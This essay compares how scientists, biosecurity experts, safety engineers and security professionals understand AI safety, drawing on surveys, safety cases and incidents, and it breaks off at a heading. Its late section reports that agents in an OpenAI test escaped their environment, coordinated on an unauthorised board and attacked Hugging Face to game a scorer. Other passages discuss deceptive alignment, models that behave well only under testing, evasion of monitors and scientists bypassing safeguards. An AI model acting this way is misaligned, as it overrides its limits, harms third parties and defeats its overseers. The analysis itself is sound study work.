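In June 2026, the journal *Nature* published a poll under the headline *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals* (FOMO is the fear of missing out). According to BizPac Review's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds* (2026), almost 48% of the 1,907 respondents felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% felt neutral. Asked about using tools such as language models to help analyse data and scientific literature, 63% said the risks outweigh the benefits.

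The 63% figure reflects respondents' judgment of tools in research, not of AI as a whole. A chemist could think that chatbots are filling the literature with rubbish and still admire AI that predicts protein structures. Another could find chatbots very useful for reading papers but fear that a future system will escape human control. The figure also doesn't show which risks the respondents had in mind.

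Almost 60% of respondents thought they would fall behind without AI tools. Some of them must therefore also have said that the tools do more harm than good, at least a fifth of the sample if everyone answered both questions. This pressure is familiar in competitive fields, and it means that a scientist's use of a tool is weak evidence that they consider it safe.

Physical scientists sound less gloomy about AI, but they answered a different question. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a survey that the American Institute of Physics ran in summer 2026 and published that August. The 2,106 respondents each chose up to three issues as the most important ones affecting science and engineering. AI came third with 49%, behind federal funding (74%) and public trust in science (61%) but ahead of research integrity. Respondents could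 choose AI for its expected benefits or its harms, and most who chose it said it could be both beneficial and detrimental.

Microbiologists were the most optimistic of the three groups. In the Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026), 73% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their research, 8% expected a negative effect, and 79% already used AI in their research. But the survey received only 63 responses, so 73% is about 46 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and this one was presumably not random.

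Differences in the questions could explain most of the gap between the 63% and the 73%. The microbiologists were thinking about their own research, while *Nature* asked whether the risks of using such tools outweigh the benefits. A microbiologist who writes papers twice as fast with AI can expect to benefit and still worry about many bad papers from everyone else. The society's respondents did worry about fabricated data, made-up references and plagiarism, and about losing the ability to think critically and write.

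The sample also matters, because *Nature*'s respondents chose to take part. At the other extreme, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three work for or with OpenAI, and they studied scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, which few scientists who dislike chatbots would join. Even if AI does speed up discovery, it could also make the scientific record less reliable.

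Scientists can also lose confidence in AI as they use it more. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) describes a survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which AI use rose from 57% to 84% in a year. Over the same year, the share of tasks at which researchers thought AI already outperformed humans fell from over half to less than a third. Like British lawyers, scientists seem to have noticed more of the tools' faults as they used them more. Newer models may have restored some of their confidence since then.

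Some strong worries about AI have little to do with safety in either sense, because even AI that produces correct, harmless proofs can end a young mathematician's career. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians, about 70% of whom said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

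### From laboratory accidents to deliberate misuse

Biologists had terms for dangerous research long before chatbots existed. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) separate three kinds of risk, following World Health Organization guidance.

| Risk | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosafety | Accidental release of, or exposure to, biological material from a laboratory | A researcher catches the virus they study |
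| Biosecurity | Someone deliberately uses material from a laboratory to cause harm | An employee steals a dangerous sample |
| Dual-use information | Published or shared results make harm easier, whether by accident or on purpose | A paper explains how to make a virus spread more easily |

A chatbot fits best in the last row, because it gives people information rather than samples. Yong-Bee Lim, in a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), says that biosecurity has historically aimed to restrict dangerous materials, equipment, knowledge and facilities to authorised people. This is fairly easy to enforce for samples in a locked freezer, but much harder for information from a model that millions of people can use at home.

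The report comes from a meeting of over 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. They thought AI could increase biological risk because chatbots could give more people the knowledge to attempt something dangerous, and specialised design tools could let people who are already skilled attempt something worse. Some stressed that people learn much laboratory skill by doing and can't easily get it from text. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the meeting and helped to organise it, so the participants may have been more worried than biologists in general.

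Ordinary biologists seem to rarely think about misuse. Greene and colleagues surveyed life scientists at one American university in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and analysed 127 responses. The questions were not about AI. Of those asked about deliberate misuse, 82% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. Yet the postdocs, students and staff most commonly answered that they had never or almost never considered it in relation to their own laboratory. Only 13% of respondents had received training on misuse, compared with 70% on accidents.

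In Haslanger's terms, preventing misuse belonged to these scientists' manifest concept of responsible research but hardly to their operative one. They may have had a good excuse, since most worked with fairly harmless organisms and thought their laboratories could do little damage. But AI could weaken that excuse, because general knowledge from many harmless laboratories may be useful to someone who works in none of them. The Microbiology Society's summary of its members' concerns doesn't mention biological weapons. Biosecurity specialists may therefore be more likely than most biologists to mean preventing catastrophic misuse when they talk about safe AI.

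Some of the virologists whom Walsh and Gronvall interviewed mentioned that AI could contribute to dangerous dual-use research, and others brought up falsified data, wrong answers and lost skills. Almost all said there should be no fixed list of experiments that are off limits on a computer. One reason was that a virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it in a laboratory, where safety rules already apply.

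They also doubted that AI would make pathogens much worse. Some argued that nature is already very good at that and that scientists themselves can't routinely do it. These objections are useful because they come from people who know how often experiments fail. But the interviewees had mostly written about virology policy, and virologists had recently been fighting what many saw as excessive regulation of their work. They were also talking about AI as it was in mid-2024, and many expected their opinions to develop.

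### Putting a number on the danger

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure expert opinion. The researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions), how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their answer would change if AI gained certain abilities.

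According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert said 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. If we take the experts' answers literally, the risk had risen to about five times their baseline before the study came out.

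I would not take them quite so literally, because a model that passes a written test may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this kind of help in a randomised trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

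| Median prediction or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be chance. The trial is less reassuring than it looks. Its percentages fit five successes in one group and four in the other, which is too few to rule out that the chatbot helped moderately. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, and the trial tested only whether AI helps beginners, not whether it helps experts do something more harmful.

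After the results, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with language models and only 5% without.

We can't infer from these numbers what biologists as a whole think. *We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, points out that Williams and colleagues invited about 1,500 experts and only 3% finished. The invitation warned that the survey could take between 5 and 15 hours. People who will spend that long forecasting epidemics probably find the subject more important than their colleagues do. According to the post, a better source is a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues,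 in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part. They were significantly concerned about engineered pathogens, though slightly more so about natural ones. The response rate was better, but 13 people is still a tiny sample.

### The same scale of harm, a different culprit

Biosecurity experts, like alignment researchers, care most about the worst cases. The NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* an engineered pathogen that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or far more. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that, before deploying a model, developers should give priority to testing for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. Biosecurity experts and alignment researchers both want tests before release because piloting a tool and watching for injuries, as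 hospitals do, would catch the harm too late.

The scales still differ, since human extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Someone who thinks about extinction might regard most biological attacks as terrible but survivable, while a public health official would see no reason to limit their concern to events worse than a pandemic.

The more basic difference is who causes the harm. In NTI's scenario, a skilled and malicious person uses AI to design a pathogen and then releases it. The AI has no goals of its own and does what the person asks. Alignment researchers usually worry about an AI that pursues a goal nobody intended. National security professionals also tend to think about hostile people, as do the AI researchers who named malicious use more often than existential risk as their greatest worry.

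Lim states the biosecurity view that biology and AI are neutral tools and that people's intentions determine the outcome. But Lim makes an exception for losing control of AI systems, which would imply that the tools themselves may act with intent. The forecasts also cover more than deliberate misuse. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, so some of the 0.3% reflects careless laboratories.

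The remedy depends on who or what poses the danger. If it is a person, stopping that person from getting the materials may be enough. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who the customer is and whether the DNA ordered resembles that of a dangerous organism. Williams and colleagues asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The experts' median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

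American policy now relies on such checks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the companies that build the AI. A separate policy from July is close to what the virologists wanted, because it does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that could help design new biological agents, unless the research involves an entity such as a country of concern.

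An alignment researcher could support DNA screening while pointing out that it doesn't change the model's goals. Screening might still help with a misaligned system, since an AI trying to make a pathogen would also need a DNA supplier. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is useful to both groups as well. By Anwar and colleagues' definition, a model is aligned if it refuses a terrorist because its developer wants it to, and misaligned if it obeys the terrorist against its developer's wishes. Biosecurity experts want the terrorist to get no help, and they don't need to settle whether a model that gave it was misaligned.

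### When protecting the public obstructs research

Safeguards that block misuse can also block legitimate work. Interviews in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that models' safeguards often restrict well-meant use. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that scores models on both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones, because the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate.

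That majority makes the problem hard even for a very good filter. Suppose one in 100,000 biology questions comes from a would-be attacker, and a filter stops 99% of those questions and 1% of the rest. It would then refuse about 1,000 legitimate questions for every one from an attacker. Those refusals could still be justified if the attacker might kill 100,000 people, but nearly everyone whose questions were refused would think the tool was broken.

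The Congressional Research Service mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described people it called "working scientists" circumventing its biological safeguards, including those that deny access to users in certain regions. Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm. To a biosecurity expert, this is a security failure whatever the scientists intended, because an attacker could use the same method, but a colleague of theirs might see only people trying to do their research.

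One compromise, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among its options, is to give verified researchers more access than the public, with monitoring. This would help a virologist at a known university more than a student or an independent researcher. It would also not restrict models that developers have published for anyone to download, since nobody can withdraw those later.

Publication is harder to fix. Scientists have to describe their methods in enough detail for a stranger to reproduce the result, and some now publish the data and the trained model too. For a few experiments on dangerous pathogens, biosecurity experts worry that someone could use those details to cause harm. An editor can reduce that risk by removing the crucial details, but this makes the paper less useful to other scientists.

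## Safety engineers and security professionals

Safety engineers call a system safe if using it in a stated setting creates no more risk of harm than people have agreed to accept. Security professionals are more concerned with what an adversary could do to a system or with it. The engineering meaning is much older than the field of AI safety. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) says that the field of system safety has worked for decades to reduce the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level.

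The evidence about engineers is mostly definitions, standards and papers criticising AI researchers. Many of the papers come from the University of York. This evidence shows what the profession teaches, but not how closely working engineers follow it under a deadline.

### The same software, three levels of risk

An engineer starts by describing the system and where people will use it, then looks for hazards. One hazard for a self-driving delivery van is that its camera misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The engineer estimates how often this would happen and how bad the result would be. Suppose a company's vans pass a million signs in fog each year, the camera misreads one in 1,000, and one misreading in 500 causes a collision. The vans would then have about two collisions a year from this hazard.

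The best remedy is to remove the hazard, for instance by keeping the vans off the road in fog. If the company can't do that, it can reduce the risk. A digital map of speed limits that corrected 95% of the misreadings would reduce collisions to one every ten years. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the company has to keep checking whether its estimates were right.

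The camera software is identical in all three versions, but the risk from this hazard is two collisions a year in one, one a decade in another, and none in the third. This is what engineers mean when they say that safety belongs to the whole system. It is also why they insist on specifying the setting in which a system will operate, which Khlaaf calls the operational design domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets, and aviation regulators certify a particular design, not aircraft in general. To an engineer, the question "Is this language model safe?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the whole system and its setting.

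### Acceptable to whom?

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is close to the definition in the ISO/IEC standard. Habli mainly adds that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. A calculation like the one for the van can't settle whether a risk is acceptable, since the pedestrians the van might hit gain little from faster deliveries.

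The definition leaves the scope of "harm" partly open. Engineers traditionally counted physical damage, and more recently some have added psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues describe growing pressure to include the ways AI can reinforce systemic harms. Habli wants engineers to consider discrimination and loss of privacy where relevant, but doesn't insist that they belong to safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition has a similar scope, but it defines a field of research, while Habli's describes a condition that a particular use of AI either meets or doesn't.

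Habli complains of "an unhealthy fixation on existential threats", but the definition does not exclude them, since human extinction is a harm and few people would find much risk of it acceptable. An alignment researcher could accept the definition unchanged and still disagree with Habli about which risks are large.

Habli also co-wrote the article telling clinicians that safety depends on how people use software, so the similarity between the clinical and engineering meanings is not entirely independent evidence that the two professions agree.

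### Does alignment get confused with safety?

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers confuse a system that does what people intended with a system that is safe. The argument dates from March 2023, a week before GPT-4's release, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A system requirement states what a system should do to satisfy the people who have a stake in it.
2. Alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Those values are also something people want from the system, so alignment is a kind of requirement.
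3. Safety means that a system does not harm people, property or the environment.
4. A system can meet its requirements and still cause harm, because the intention behind them was harmful or because they had effects that nobody considered.
5. Showing that a system is aligned therefore does not show that it is safe.

Khlaaf adds that companies can use the confusion to avoid responsibility, by presenting work on alignment as if it were a safety assessment.

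The fourth step is hard to deny. Suppose an ambulance service tells an AI dispatcher to minimise the average response time. Of every 100 calls, 95 come from the city and five from remote villages. The AI stations more ambulances in the city, where the wait falls from 9 minutes to 8, but the wait in the villages rises from 20 minutes to 35. The average falls from 9.55 minutes to 9.35, so the dispatcher has met a well-meant specification, but a villager whose heart stops will probably die before help arrives.

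If the managers knew about the villages and accepted the longer waits, the AI did what they intended and Khlaaf is right. If they never thought about the villages, an alignment researcher can give the same answer as for the self-driving car, that the AI did not do what they really wanted. That answer keeps alignment linked to safety, but it makes alignment much harder to check. To find out whether the dispatcher is aligned in this sense, somebody has to work out who might be harmed and how badly, which is a hazard analysis. Habli makes a related point about the gap between what people want from an AI and what they specify. Engineers can't test a system against wishes that nobody has specified.

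Khlaaf's accusation doesn't apply to all alignment researchers. Anwar and colleagues, for example, say explicitly that an aligned system can fail. Khlaaf also goes too far in saying that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. A system with the wrong goal is a hazard, so correcting the goal reduces risk, just as fixing a faulty sensor does.

### A component that knows about the test

Alignment researchers reasonably reply that engineers developed many of their methods for components that break, not for components that pursue goals. If a valve opens correctly in 10,000 tests in a row, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000, provided that conditions in use are like those in the tests. But an AI system that can tell tests from real use, as a valve can't, might behave well in all 10,000 tests and badly afterwards.

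Backup systems have the same weakness. Two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will together miss only one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent. That figure is unreliable if the AI looks for actions both monitors would miss.

Engineers also need to know what the hazards are, and Khlaaf concedes that nobody can yet quantify the new ways in which machine learning models fail, which makes it difficult to say how much risk is tolerable. Many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification says, don't carry over to these models, whose designers decide how they learn but not what they learn.

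Khlaaf's solution is to assess each intended use separately, starting from a list that includes 17 areas of application, such as law, journalism and human health. This works for an AI scribe but is much less practical for an agent sold to do whatever customers ask. Habli likewise thinks hazard analysis is feasible for narrow-purpose AI but much harder for general-purpose AI, partly because the organisations that deploy it often can't examine the model or its training data.

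The engineering approach is still of some use for misaligned AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as one of two hazardous events in a sample analysis. So engineers can list a scheming AI as a hazard, but they lack a good way to estimate how likely it is.

The severity of the harm also complicates the risk calculation. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by one in ten or one in a billion is still infinity, so a reckless project and a careful one get the same result. Counting only people alive today avoids this, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction then amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths.

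British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With 8,000 expected deaths, that rule would require enormous spending. An engineer would still want to know where the one-in-a-million figure came from.

### How a safety case works

Engineers use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins and colleagues trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health care organisations and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Feakins and colleagues also cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one popular format, a diagram that links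 each claim to its support.

A very small safety case for an AI scribe, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Setting | The scribe drafts notes for routine adult appointments at one hospital, and a clinician reads and signs every note |
| Claim | Allergies missing from the notes will lead to no more than two dangerous prescriptions a year |
| Argument | Two separate checks protect the patient: the clinician who reads the note, and prescribing software with its own list of allergies |
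| Evidence | In a trial, the scribe left out 2% of allergies, clinicians noticed 75% of the omissions, and the software blocked 90% of prescriptions for drugs to which patients were allergic |

If patients mention an allergy at 2,000 appointments a year, the scribe will omit the allergy 40 times, and clinicians will miss ten of those omissions. Even if doctors prescribed the wrong drug to all ten patients, the software would stop nine of the prescriptions. The expected result is one dangerous prescription a year, within the limit of two.

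A good reviewer would ask where the software gets its list. If the hospital updates the list from the signed notes, an allergy missing from the note will be missing from the list too. All ten prescriptions would then get past the software, which is five times the limit. The safety case would fail even if all the trial results were correct, because the two checks were not independent.

Safety engineers want a safety case to include an argument for how the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI model's safety case for omitting this argument between the claim that the model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and the evidence for it. Without the argument, a reviewer can check whether the evidence is accurate but not whether it supports the claim.

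A real safety case would cover many more hazards, and the hospital would revise it when the supplier changed the model or when clinicians began using the scribe in the emergency department.

### Safety cases in hospitals and AI companies

The English health service has two clinical risk standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a safety case, which each organisation's clinical safety officer, a registered clinician, must approve. A hospital therefore makes its own argument that the software is safe on its wards instead of relying on the supplier's.

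AI researchers applied the idea to much larger harms. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers argue their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that strong enough controls would prevent one. For more capable models, the developer could argue that the model is trustworthy, or rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

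Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about development as well as deployment. It equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk, which is nearly Habli's definition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI also moved toward safety cases in late 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, introduced safety cases at the company and required a review before a model moves from research to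 use by staff, and another before public release.

The documents share a name and a basic structure, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Health software in England | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical hazard | A wrong dose or a missing allergy | A model that helps someone make a weapon, or that deceives its testers |
| Typical evidence | Trials, a log of known hazards, and incidents reported by staff | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and monitoring |
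| Reviewer | Clinical safety officers at the manufacturer and at the hospital | Mainly the developer itself, in some cases with outside assessors |

A hospital manager who hears that the model behind an AI scribe has a safety case could easily misunderstand it. The developer may have argued convincingly that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but never considered whether the scribe might record a patient's allergies wrongly. Likewise, a hospital's safety case for a scribe is no evidence of how much the same model could help a terrorist.

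The reviewers differ in independence as well as expertise. A manufacturer's clinical safety officer is hardly independent, but the hospital that will use the software has to make a second safety case. AI developers have no close equivalent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their scrutiny is useful, but evaluating a model does not in itself give an organisation the power to stop its release.

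Feakins and colleagues also think that AI developers begin safety work too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests help confirm that those decisions worked. They argue that much of the AI work instead treats a finished model as safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's plan to require documentation during training partly answers this criticism, but a company could still write the documents after making the important decisions. Engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a safety case that merely approves what an organisation already wanted to do.

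Some people worried about AI catastrophe expect safety cases to become a formality. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals to let AI companies proceed unless outside auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let the work continue, so companies would carry on much as before but with a stamp of approval.

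An engineer could answer that an operator who can't make a convincing safety case for a nuclear plant shouldn't run it. On this view, the lack of a convincing safety argument for powerful AI is a reason not to run it, rather than a flaw in the method. But Westover is predicting what auditors will do, and may well be right. The nuclear industry has had decades to agree on what good evidence looks like, while an auditor who rejected an AI safety case today would have few accepted standards to cite.

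Westover also objects that a safety case for releasing a model doesn't cover other dangers, such as someone stealing the model before its release. A company needs security to prevent such theft.

### Security means an adversary

Security is protection against someone who intends to cause harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain how it differs from safety with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might change a few characters, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number she calculates from the message. If Bob's calculation gives a different number, he knows something went wrong. But the checksum won't catch Eve, an intruder who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares only with Bob.

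A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but insecure if hackers can take control of it. A medical AI can be secure against data theft and still harm patients because of bias in its training. Safety and security also affect each other, since a hijacked car may crash.

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from the world. Asking whether anyone intended harm usually gives the same answer, but the two tests can differ in cases of misuse. If a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and it simply answers, this is a safety problem by Khlaaf's test, because the harm goes from the system to the world. Lin and colleagues would look at the terrorist's intent, and they treat malicious exploitation of an AI as a security problem.

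A misaligned AI is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, because no person meant to cause harm. But an AI that tries to avoid its monitors is more like an attacker than a random fault, since it can work around any check it understands. Alignment researchers may therefore need security methods for what Lin and colleagues call a safety problem.

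In government, "security" can also mean protecting the country. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for instance, became the AI Security Institute in 2025. National security professionals focus on enemies, so they might seem unlikely to worry about an AI that escapes control without an enemy's help.

### What US national security professionals fear

The best evidence on this is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, and the median was ten years of government experience. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey and was a project partner.

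When asked to rank threats from advanced AI to US national security, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, followed by security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI, both at 39%.

Respondents also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreports this result as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. Half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or higher, and 87% put it at 10% or higher.

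Respondents were much less pessimistic about mass death than about loss of control. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. The median estimate was therefore below 5%, even though this question covered a much longer period than the one about control. Many respondents evidently think people could lose control of AI without millions of deaths. Many alignment researchers would consider permanent loss of control a catastrophe even if nobody died.

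On nuclear weapons, these professionals sounded more like safety engineers. Nearly all respondents (96%) agreed that humans should make any decision to use these weapons. The survey also asked 42 specialists to choose their top three risks from AI in nuclear weapon systems. Of the specialists, 62% chose each of two risks that can arise without an enemy attacking the AI: wrong or ambiguous recommendations from the AI, and people trusting it too much when they have little time to decide.

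This is evidence that people outside the alignment field don't dismiss catastrophic risk, but it is weaker than it looks. More than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were familiar with arguments about AI even though they didn't work in alignment research. People who think the dangers are exaggerated may also be less willing to answer over 70 questions about them. The foreword says the sample size was meant to keep the respondents from being too biased in either direction, but a larger sample doesn't correct for who chooses to reply.

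Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke out of the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, these all happened after the survey closed, so they could not have pushed the answers higher.

One survey question came close to the engineers' idea of acceptable risk, although the survey didn't ask what "safe" means. Respondents gave the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept to maintain US leadership in AI. Among those who also estimated the actual risk, 61% put it at or above their own limit. That 61% includes anyone whose estimate equaled their limit, even if both were zero. The answers show only what people with careers in US national security would accept, though many of the 10 million dead could be in countries that gain nothing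 from American leadership.

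## The meanings tested on the same cases

The four cases below show where the groups' meanings of safety lead to different verdicts. No survey has put these cases to the groups, so the verdicts are inferences from each group's definition. Many clinicians and engineers would reject the verdicts attributed to their group.

### A sepsis alert in a new hospital

Suppose a company sells software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In testing, it found 95% of cases. A hospital then uses it on 10,000 patients. Of the 200 who develop sepsis, it finds 80%, so it misses 40 patients instead of the 10 that the test results implied. Nobody has tampered with the software, and it looks for the signs of sepsis its makers trained it on, just as they intended. It may do worse because the hospital's patients are older, or its laboratory slower, than where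 it was tested.

A clinician would probably call the alert unsafe in this hospital, but how much harm it does at a given accuracy depends on how staff use it. Suppose that staff without the alert would miss 30 of the 200 cases. If they keep looking as carefully as before, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, only six patients go undiagnosed, 24 fewer than without the alert. If they stop looking and wait for the alert, 40 go undiagnosed, ten more than without it.

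A scientist would check whether the drop could be due to chance. With 200 cases, chance would typically move the result by no more than five or six percentage points, so a fall of 15 points means the original finding does not hold for these patients. An engineer would say the hospital is using the alert outside the setting the evidence covers, and that somebody has to test it again.

Negligence law generally requires reasonable care, not perfection, so a lawyer's judgment could depend on how the hospital used the alert. A hospital that tried it on its own patients, told staff about the 80% and kept a second check in place might have met its duties even though the software still misses 40 people, while one that relied on the brochure might not have.

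Under Anwar and colleagues' definition, the alert is aligned but not good enough. Alignment researchers would still find the problem familiar, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers systems used in conditions unlike those they were trained in. But few would see this as the kind of failure their field exists to prevent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

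Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to find out why the agents did it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

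OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. They believed that the automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined because it would help the group.

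The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that inquiries into serious incidents should ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives, which is how an alignment researcher would investigate an accident. Wijk and colleagues answered only part of this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their silence on that subject doesn't indicate that METR thinks safeguards are unimportant.

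California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI’s attack on Hugging Face", which makes the company the attacker, and dismisses stories of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Bonta argues the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

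That argument depends on what OpenAI knew, what it had promised and what precautions it took, and hardly at all on whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scorer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Xinhua adds the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. No court has ruled on any of this.

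The two approaches partly overlap. Bonta also describes the models themselves as unpredictable and prone to deception, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company tried to understand why its safeguards failed.

### A false tip to the police

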